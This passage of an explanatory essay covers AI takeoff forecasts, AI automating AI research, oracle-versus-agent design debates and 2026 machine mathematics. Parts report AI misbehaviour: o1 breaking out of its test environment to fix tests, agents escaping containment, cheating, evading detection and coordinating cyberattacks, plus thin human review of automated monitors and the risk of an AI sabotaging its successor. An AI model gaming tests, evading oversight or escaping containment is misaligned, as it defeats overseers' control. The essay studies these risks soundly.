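The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the view that self-improving AI will go through a long period of accelerating growth and end up far more intelligent than people. Growth like that is rare, so he thinks people who predict it need unusually strong evidence. He thinks they lack it because ideas get harder to find, research can hit bottlenecks and hardware has physical limits.

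He also argues that computing power has grown exponentially, but the resulting gains in performance at tasks such as chess have been closer to linear. If intelligence works the same way, even a feedback loop that makes the inputs to AI grow exponentially would only improve AI at a steady rate.

Recent data fit the pattern he describes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score, rises by roughly 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, according to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. But whether steady gains are slow depends on how much improvement a point represents. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score ten times the opponent's, and an 800-point lead makes it a hundred times. If a program gained 400 points a year, its rating would rise linearly, but the ratio of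 its expected score to that of an opponent with a fixed rating would grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each year.

Thorstad's argument is also about sustained acceleration, which a short interval doesn't require. His case is stronger against the claim that AI will improve without limit than against the claim that it could reach superintelligence in a few years.

### How much does better AI help AI research?

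Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a point of intelligence is worth to AI research, rather than in general. They want to know whether progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips.

In their basic model, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI's score on the Epoch index by about 0.065 points. They estimate that a 1% increase in total research effort eventually improves algorithms by about 1%. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points therefore has to raise research productivity by 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

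They estimate that the true figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a 9% increase per point gives that fourfold gain, while 15% per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

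Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining. They think the input they chose is generous, because the staff probably overestimated their own gains. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. People can also misjudge how AI affects their productivity. An earlier METR study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

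But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each point has been rising. If the last 8 of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19%, well above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain. The 15% figure assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times a year. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled each year, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. They call their calculation very rough, and it doesn't rule out that AI progress is already self-sustaining or soon will be.

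Acceleration could also be confined to certain skills. AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but some of these tasks leave little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Or suppose that two steps in training an AI each use half of the computing power. If AI researchers made one step use almost none, the total would fall by only about half, and further progress would depend on the other step.

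Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then slows. They also think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills than in all skills. AI might then become far better than people at mathematics and programming years before it is superintelligent in virtually all domains.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

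Tadepalli's October 2026 paper is the most detailed attempt so far to check the conditions for a software intelligence explosion against data. In his model, an explosion requires both capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (its output per unit of computing power) to improve quickly enough. Doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency.

For each, he estimates a return similar to r, which has to be above 1. The efficiency return is simpler to calculate. He estimates that AI's efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year, and the number of staff at leading AI companies about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 1.07.

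Nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so the capability return has to be estimated indirectly. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He then estimates how research work is spread across short and long tasks. In his central case, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take on 60% of the work that still required people. If people still had to do half of all research, one doubling would leave them with 20% of it and a second would leave them with 8%.

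From these figures, Tadepalli gets a central estimate of 3.45 for the capability return.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| Return | Central estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

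Both returns were above 1, the condition for an explosion, in 49% of the simulations. Capability alone improved fast enough in 37%, efficiency alone did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs and he doesn't think such noisy data can support a precise probability. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

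### Why efficiency is the weak side

The trouble is that nobody knows how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Tadepalli averages four estimates:

- The cost of running openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. He gives this half of the weight, because it comes closest to what the model needs.
- The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months.
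- The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved every 9 months.
- The part of the gains in training efficiency that doesn't depend on scale, from the work by Gundlach and colleagues, was only about 9% a year.

The last estimate is far below the others. If Tadepalli had left it out and kept the relative weights of the rest, the efficiency return would have been about 1.26. If he had used it alone, the return would have been about 0.1, which would have ruled out an explosion.

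In the model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one.

The capability return is less certain than it looks, though. Tadepalli's estimate of how research work is spread across tasks comes from the METR tasks that skilled people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of these took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Real research projects can last months. When he included tasks of one to four hours in the calculation, each doubling of the time horizon automated much less of the remaining work. The capability return would be a little under 1.4 either with that figure or if extra work on one task couldn't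 make up at all for too little work on another. With both changes, it would be about 0.5.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out several things that could matter a lot. It includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. Counting experiments as a research input, as he does for his upper estimate of input growth, would have lowered the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8. The model may also understate the speed of takeoff, because it treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only a gain in efficiency, while the AI Futures Project expects such judgement to be the main cause of a very fast takeoff. Finally, the model assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens after AI has fully automated research.

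Whether the lower return is just above or just below 1 makes only a modest difference to the length of the interval. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and β in the standard growth equation is 0.5. Ten doublings then take 60 months with a return of exactly 1, and about 54 months with a return of 1.07. They take about 17 months at the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval for the lower return, and about 14 years at the bottom. These durations are only illustrative, because automating research would probably shorten the first doubling too. But they suggest that his data are compatible with both a short interval and a very long one.

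### What AI companies and METR have measured

AI companies can directly observe AI doing research, and in 2026 they published more about it than before. Pistillo et al. and Cunningham et al. collected the figures below from the companies and from METR.

| Who measured it | When | What | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
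| Anthropic | November 2026 | Share of new code that Claude wrote | Over 90% |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64%, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | AI work for each day of human work in its research organisation | 5.7 workdays |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Share of research computing used to run AI for coding | Up 100-fold in six months |
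| METR | 2026 | Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks | About twice the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |

Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster it makes their research. An AI agent might spend a whole workday on an approach that a good researcher would have rejected in five minutes. AI can also write most of a company's code without doubling the number of useful discoveries.

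Anthropic's 26% figure is more informative because it covers the whole range of research work. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task, rated how far AI had automated each, and weighted the tasks by the staff time they took. It published the totals but not the task list or individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the totals.

An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but the effect on the speed of research could still be modest at this stage. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do 26% of research tasks and people had to do the rest, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise output only about 2.2-fold. That limit rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks. The comparison is rough because leading a task isn't quite the same as being able to do it alone, and Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

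METR's estimate is the only one in the table that directly concerns the speed of progress. METR found that AI was probably contributing to the doubled pace, but other causes, such as more chips and staff, may have contributed too. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where AI was likely to improve fastest anyway. In August 2025, superforecasters gave only an 8% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experts gave 20%. A doubling on some tasks is well short of that, but it is still notable because it came early.

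By November 2026, Anthropic had said it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which implies it didn't think it had yet.

People still make the most important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff at the leading companies set the overall direction of research and decide whether to take major steps, such as releasing a model. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was the only meaningful job left for a person. The companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 AI will be able to develop its successors without human involvement.

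Checking AI's work could also have slowed research, because people read much more slowly than AI writes. The companies have mostly avoided this delay by having AI do the checking. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, consider this reliance on AI checking dangerous because people could miss an AI sabotaging its successor.

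Outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish, and each company uses its own measures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, recommends that companies develop standard ways to track how much of their research is done by AI. It notes that a company may not want to share such figures if its competitors don't. It also suggests that planners who assume a slow path to advanced AI should reconsider once AI has largely automated more than half of AI research.

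Cunningham and colleagues request more specific information, including how quickly each company's algorithms are improving, how it divides its research budget between staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of its technical advances comes from AI. Companies could publish these figures without revealing how their models work. The rate of algorithmic improvement would be especially useful, because both their estimate and Tadepalli's could fall on either side of the threshold depending on that rate.

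## How does an oracle differ from an agent, and would it stay one?

Most of the AI researchers in these models are agents. They write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. An oracle would only answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. Some writers have proposed building advanced AI as an oracle because it seems safer. Others expect oracles to be weaker than agents, or to become agents eventually.

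### One request, four kinds of system

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described four kinds of advanced AI: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Suppose a city wants to reduce its traffic jams:

- An oracle answers a question. Officials ask what would cut delays the most, it tells them to retime the lights at 40 junctions, and they decide whether to do so.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. Officials tell it to cut rush-hour delays by a tenth, and it retimes the lights itself.
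- A sovereign pursues a long-term objective without waiting for commands. It runs the city's transport, and might change the bus routes or raise parking charges without anyone having asked.
- A tool does a calculation without pursuing any goal. It simulates thousands of ways to time the lights and lists them in order of predicted delay.

Genies and sovereigns are both agents, and the difference between them is small. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for a 2014 reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, points out that an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own would count as a sovereign, even though the word suggests great power.

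An oracle could be a tool, or it could be an agent that can act only by answering. Both might list the same 40 junctions, so officials couldn't tell from one answer which they had. The difference would matter if the agent had a goal of its own and could advance it by choosing its words.

Bostrom thought each kind could more or less do the work of the others. A sovereign could restrict itself to answering questions, and a good enough oracle could explain how to build a genie. The choice between them is therefore mainly about how people keep control. Bostrom didn't think oracles were obviously the safest option, because even an oracle that worked perfectly would give its operator immense power. A genie or a sovereign could also describe its plan before carrying it out, which would provide some of the protection of an oracle. But if the AI describes a complicated future briefly, it can only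 warn people about details it realises they might dislike.

Developers could also restrict an oracle's contact with the outside world, but its answers would still have effects through the people who read them.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

The best-known argument for AI that doesn't act came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell didn't recommend the Singularity Institute, the AI safety charity where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

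Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of an alternative to an agent. It scores each route on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Users who don't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software isn't designed to make them go anywhere, so tricking them would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky described the difference as a single step in a program. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. He thought this was possible for nearly all existing software, so he expected AGI to work as a tool by default.

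He distinguished his tool from the oracles that the institute had discussed, which were usually agents trapped in a box or agents carefully designed with the goal of being helpful. His tool had no goals, so nobody would need to contain or design them.

Karnofsky also replied to three objections. The first was that self-improving AI must be an agent. He answered that people could run an improvement process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. The second was that a tool might need more data, and he answered that it could report this and explain why. The third was that somebody might build an agent to gain power over rivals. He thought this person would probably ignore any theory of safe agents too, so the solution was better security. He concedes quite a lot in this last reply, since he allows that people may build agents even when they could have safer tools.

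Karnofsky preferred tools partly because he was deeply pessimistic about agents. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from switching on a vastly superhuman agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the argument that it was safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

### Is giving advice so simple?

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky later in 2012 that most of the difficulty was hidden in the step "summarise the calculation for a person". A route is easy to show on a map, but the full reason for a chess program's move is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, researchers may have no way to check. The AI has to choose what to tell them, and its designers have to give it a standard for choosing.

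Both of the obvious standards for choosing an oracle's answers can go wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of an AI that prefers answers that turn out to be accurate. A patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will certainly die of it soon, he takes his own life in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the AI prefers answers that lead to good results, it may tell people useful lies. Yudkowsky didn't claim any particular failure was certain, but he thought people would find such problems only when they tried to turn "just make suggestions" into exact instructions for a program.

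He also doubted that the calculation itself would be harmless. No program can examine every possible plan, so it needs clever ways to search. Computer scientists took about 30 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need 20 moves and to find a program that solves every position within 20. An AI that did better would have to carry out original research while working out its answer. Bostrom similarly worried that a very capable search process might plan how to conduct its own search, and that such a plan could begin with acquiring more computers and stopping anyone from interrupting. He suggested it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see which criteria determined its behaviour.

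In an older statement quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, Yudkowsky goes further and says that an oracle needs goals just to decide how to think. For example, someone who tells you the time had to buy a watch and look at it first, even though they don't seem to be pursuing a goal.

This argument proves less than it may seem to. A good oracle has to select some lines of thought and reject others, but it can stop once it has an answer. A chess program searches very hard for a strong move without making any plans about its next opponent. The disagreement is about whether a much more general search would also be limited to the question it was given, and neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky could test that in 2012.

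A tool's honest answer might also lead its users to turn it into an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical case in which people ask a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, and since it may be better than anything else at carrying out the plan, the best plan could be to let it act. This could happen even if the tool doesn't want anything. Its users can refuse, but they would then have to accept a plan they have reason to think is worse.

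### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether one system had to do everything. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains his view with Google Translate and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. These were separate AIs, and nobody had any reason to build one that did both jobs. Drexler expected superintelligence to likewise consist of many services, each turning a certain kind of input into a certain kind of output.

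In the traffic example, one service might forecast journeys, another might design the light timings, and a third might check that ambulances could still get through. Together they could plan traffic far better than any human team, without any of them having goals for the city.

Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt this. A modern economy has too many tasks for people to write special software for each, and some tasks would change before the software was finished. Software that learns new tasks by itself would be a great advantage.

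Drexler accepted that people might also build agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated". The same post argues that anyone who can build well-behaved AI out of tools can probably use similar methods to build a dangerous agent. Safe services would then be useful, but they wouldn't prevent anyone from building one.

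### The economic argument for agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, gives two arguments that agents would outcompete tools. The economic argument is that people are slow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only make the system twice as fast. As the program gets faster, the supervisor accounts for more of the remaining delay, and the owner gains more by removing the supervisor. A recent example is Claude's long waits for people at Anthropic.

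A human supervisor might also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that the programs suggested. Gwern says that from around 2007 players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Supervisors can also lose skills they rarely use, as drivers can when they depend on satellite navigation.

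Customers also often want a task done for them rather than advice on how to do it. Someone going to the airport, for example, needs directions only because nobody has offered to drive them. Regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but Gwern thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

An oracle's owners turn it into an agent, or replace it with one, because they can make more money that way, so the oracle doesn't have to change by itself.

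### Do agents learn better?

Gwern also argues that the best agents would be better than the best tools even at answering questions. Part of his case is nearly true by definition. An agent that finds no useful action can just answer, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has had enough experience to know when acting doesn't help.

An AI can learn much more efficiently if it chooses its own data. Suppose it has to find a secret cut-off between 1 and 1,000, and each example tells it whether some number is above or below the cut-off. With random examples, it needs roughly a thousand to find the cut-off to within about one. If it can choose the numbers, it asks about 500, then 250 or 750, and so on, and needs only ten examples, about a hundredth as many.

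An AI can also choose which parts of its input to study closely, how long to think about a problem, which examples to train on and how to design the next AI. Gwern says developers often get the best results when they let the AI learn to make these choices through reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and gets a reward for good outcomes.

AlphaGo is one of his main examples. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because this let it explore positions that had not come up in human games. A system that only studies human games may be unable to respond well to a move so bad that no human would play it.

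But most of these choices have no direct effect on the outside world. An AI can decide to think for another minute, or to practise on harder problems, and still be an oracle that only gives people answers. AlphaGo's games against itself took place inside a computer. Gwern's examples are therefore better evidence that good oracles will learn by trial and error than that they will need permission to act. Gwern's argument is stronger in fields like biology, where learning something new often means doing an experiment. Even there, an oracle could propose the experiment and let people carry it out, though this brings back the delays from the economic argument.

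Gwern thinks the boundary is less clear. He points out that Google continually tests changes to Google Maps on its users and keeps the ones that increase use. The product affects where people drive, and their behaviour affects how Google changes the product. He suggests that Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool may have become a kind of agent without anyone planning it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

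An oracle's answers can affect whether they turn out to be true. Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. The chance is 10% unless the published figure is above 50%, in which case customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. The oracle would be right whether it published 10% or 99%.

A common way to grade such forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the bank failed, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. On average, the forecast of 10% scores 0.09 and the forecast of 99% scores about 0.01. If developers test several versions of the oracle in public and keep the most accurate, they will tend to keep the one that makes banks fail. This can happen even though nobody gave the oracle any goal about banks and it only gave correct answers.

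In other cases, no answer is right. Suppose drivers choose a road if the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or lower, and avoid it if the forecast is higher. The true chance of a jam is 80% if they choose the road and 20% if they avoid it. A forecast of 20% then makes the true chance 80%, and a forecast of 80% makes it 20%.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested grading an oracle only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody sees its answer, so that it gains nothing by influencing people. It would then give the bank a 10% chance of failing, which is probably the forecast people would want. But its forecasts describe what happens when nobody reads them, so its forecast for the road could be badly wrong once drivers start using it.

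### Bengio's Scientist AI

A newer design is meant to address both this problem and the risk that an oracle has hidden goals. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls it "Scientist AI". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that current training methods teach AI to pursue goals that nobody intended. Language models learn to imitate text by people, who have goals. Developers then reward the models for answers that users like, which can teach them to influence users instead of informing them.

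Scientist AI would work in three stages. The first would prepare the training data by separating what people say from what is true. If a bank says on its website that its deposits are safe, the data would record only that the bank made this claim on a certain date. "The deposits are safe" would be a separate statement that might be true or false. A direct measurement or a mathematical proof could go into the data as a fact, but most text would count only as a record of what someone said.

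In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true. The target is the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from some initial beliefs and updating them correctly on everything in the dataset. The Predictor could answer immediately or get help from another model, the Explainer. Asked about the deposits, the Explainer might suggest that the bank has large hidden losses. The Predictor would then estimate how likely that is and take it into account. This should let people ask whether the deposits are safe and find out what the evidence supports, rather than what a banker would say.

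In the last stage, ordinary code would either release or withhold the answer. It would query the Predictor for the probability of serious harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. For example, if releasing the answer raised the chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the code could withhold it.

The central rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Developers couldn't even choose between saved versions by how accurate they had been in public use, the practice that caused the trouble with the bank. The Predictor could still estimate what would happen if it published 10% or 99%. Separate code would then choose between the accurate answers, using rules that people can inspect. Because both answers would be accurate, whoever writes the rules has to decide that it is better for the bank to survive.

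Bengio and colleagues also argue mathematically that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their upper limit on the probability is the largest share of possible Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, multiplied by how many times more common training could make dangerous ones. If one in a million were dangerous and training could make them 100 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most 1 in 10,000.

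These figures are invented, and the limit is reassuring only if the real numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because causing serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and nothing in training would reward them. Their argument is plausible but theoretical, and they admit it doesn't completely rule out a hidden goal-seeking process inside the network. Their result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several Predictors interacting.

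The method also wouldn't keep the system an oracle. Bengio and colleagues say that people could use the Predictor as part of an agent. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the design, explains in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that separate code would do things like searching and using tools. LawZero also wants Scientist AI to monitor companies' agents and block dangerous actions.

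Scientist AI was still at an early stage in late 2026. LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, or $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that would prepare the data, but not a finished method. In November 2026, Be Giant said researchers were still building the system.

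When LawZero launched, Bengio said he wanted to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. He also said that an AI guarding an agent must be at least as smart as the agent. It will be hard to know whether a Scientist AI can be that smart until somebody trains one at that scale.

### What happened with language models

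The history of language models gives some evidence on these predictions. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next piece of text. It had no tools and could only produce text, but that text could include translations, summaries of documents and computer code.

One model could do many different things, which went against Drexler's expectation of separate services. Karnofsky's expectation held up better, because for a few years the most general AI systems mostly gave people text to use or ignore. Yudkowsky's claim that an AI needs goals to answer questions looks weaker now, since GPT-3 became useful without anyone giving it a goal beyond predicting text. But GPT-3's answers were far from superhuman, so it is weaker evidence about the very capable systems that he and Bostrom had in mind.

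Language models also worked quite differently from Karnofsky's tool. They had no programmed step that scored possible actions and could display the scores, so users couldn't inspect the reasoning as he had hoped. Gwern notes that GPT-3 could convincingly play an agent just by predicting text, because people with goals had written so much of it.

Companies then connected their models to search engines, programming tools and other software, and used reinforcement learning to train them to complete tasks. Connecting them is fairly simple, because a language model can write a command as text, and a small program can run the command and send back the result. Karnofsky was right that developers can build a system that works out an action without carrying it out, but they can usually add the ability to carry it out later without much difficulty.

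This strongly supports Gwern's economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), a page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI companies make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Bengio disagrees with the companies' choice but explains it similarly. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported that he acknowledged most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents, under pressure to make quick profits and reduce costs.

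The evidence on Gwern's learning argument is more mixed. Language models got much of their general knowledge from a fixed collection of text they didn't choose. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, though it later made the models much better at mathematics and programming. As with AlphaGo, imitation came first and practice followed. But someone who asks one of these models a mathematics question and only reads the answer is still using it as an oracle. The benefit of practice doesn't show that a system has to act in the world to give excellent answers.

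Some agents have also done things that nobody asked for. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes more serious incidents, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks. These cases support the worry that an AI trained to get results may find unwanted ways to get them. They are weaker evidence about oracles, because these systems could do more than answer questions.

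Most current agents are closer to Bostrom's genies than to his sovereigns, because they do a task for a person and then stop. Drexler's view that AI would do bounded tasks has proved more accurate than his view that it would consist of separate systems. But a company can extend the task from an hour to a month without changing the design, and a genie that works for a month with little supervision begins to resemble a sovereign.

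The leading companies mostly chose to build agents, so nobody knows how well an answer-only system would have done with the same money and computing power. It's also unclear whether an oracle much smarter than people would develop goals of its own if its training never rewarded it for the effects of its answers.

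## Would a superintelligent oracle arrive before a superintelligent agent?

A superintelligent AI in Metaculus's sense can do every task at least as well as the best people, including answering questions. If an oracle only has to answer questions, anyone who builds such an AI also has a superintelligent oracle. The oracle therefore can't come later, and it comes earlier if AI gets good at answering questions before it gets good at everything else.

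This argument fails under two readings of "superintelligent oracle". If an oracle must do nothing except answer questions, companies could build a superintelligent agent without ever building an oracle. The argument could also fail if "superintelligent" means far better than the best experts, because Metaculus's superintelligent AI only has to equal them. Equalling people at everything could turn out to be easier than greatly exceeding them at answering questions, in which case the agent would arrive first.

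### Two forecasts that don't fit together

The Metaculus forecasts from late October 2025 only partly support the argument. Forecasters on Barnett's question expected an oracle about 22 months after weak AGI. The forecast for superintelligent AI, which Metaculus listed beside Anthony's question on weak AGI, was about 33 months. The oracle comes first in these medians, as the argument implies, but the order is reversed in the upper quartiles.

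| Forecast, in months after weak AGI | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, slightly earlier in autumn 2025 | 238 | 4.6 | 20.0 | 110 |
| Oracle, late October 2025 | 240 | 5.0 | 22.4 | 159 |
| Superintelligent AI, late October 2025 | 332 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 |

One group of forecasters gave superintelligent AI a 75% chance of arriving within 135 months. Another group gave a superintelligent oracle a 75% chance of arriving within 159 months, so its chance of arriving within 135 months was lower. If both groups took an oracle to be any system that answers questions well enough, their forecasts can't both be right, because a superintelligent AI would also count as an oracle.

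The reversal may well be an accident. When Barnett's question had 238 forecasters, its upper quartile was 110 months, well below 135. After two more people joined, and others may have changed their forecasts, the upper quartile rose by four years while the median rose by less than three months. Forecasters spread their probability thinly over the later decades, so moving a few percentage points can shift the upper quartile a long way. In late 2024 the two upper quartiles were in the expected order.

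Other explanations are possible, but they are all guesses. Only 240 people answered the oracle question, so at least 92 of the 332 who forecast superintelligent AI didn't. The scale ends at 30 years for the oracle question and at 50 for the superintelligent AI question, so someone with the same belief about both might answer them slightly differently. Some forecasters may also have used one of the stricter readings of "oracle" and doubted that anyone would build a system that only answers questions.

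The ten-month difference between the medians is therefore weak evidence about how long an oracle's lead would be. It isn't a forecast of the lead either, because neither group was asked for one and the difference between two medians can be far from the median difference.

### Why an oracle could come first

The most obvious reason to expect an oracle first is that it doesn't need a body. Metaculus's superintelligent AI has to match the best surgeons and athletes, which requires very good robots. But an agent that works entirely on computers doesn't need robots either. Forecasters may have allowed some of the ten months for robotics, and that part is weak evidence about whether answering is easier than acting.

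Mistakes are also easier to fix in an answer than in a long series of actions. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and can't undo its mistakes, it completes a 200-step task without error only about 13% of the time. A difficult answer can take as many steps to work out, but an oracle can go back and correct a step before anyone has relied on it. An agent that has already sent the wrong email or deleted the wrong file can't always undo the mistake. The oracle's advantage shrinks when an agent can practise in a simulation or test its work before using it, as programmers usually can.

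A third reason is that AI's abilities are uneven. AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that the first machine to equal people at every skill would be much better than them at many skills, because it would have passed them at different times. If AI surpasses people early at answering questions, a superintelligent oracle could even arrive before human-level AI in the strict sense. A few Metaculus forecasters seem to expect something close to this. When Barnett's question had 238 forecasters, they gave a 3.7% chance that the oracle would follow weak AGI within about a day, compared with about 1% for superintelligent AI in July 2025.

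AI also tends to improve fastest where a computer can check its answers, and mathematics is the clearest example. An AI that is asked whether a statement is true and returns a proof is acting as an oracle.

### A year of machine mathematics

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had found the solutions in existing papers rather than solving the problems itself. The mathematician who keeps a website of Erdős's problems had missed those papers.

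Four months later, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that experts had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. At least five of the model's attempts were probably right, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, but experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. OpenAI's researchers also sometimes prompted the model to clarify or refine its reasoning.

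Progress after that was rapid. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions or substantial progress on ten more problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had been open for at least a decade, and that OpenAI had written every proof in full in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

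In September OpenAI said a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The model took 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denied.

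Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of some famous conjectures among them. How much of this is correct is still partly unknown:

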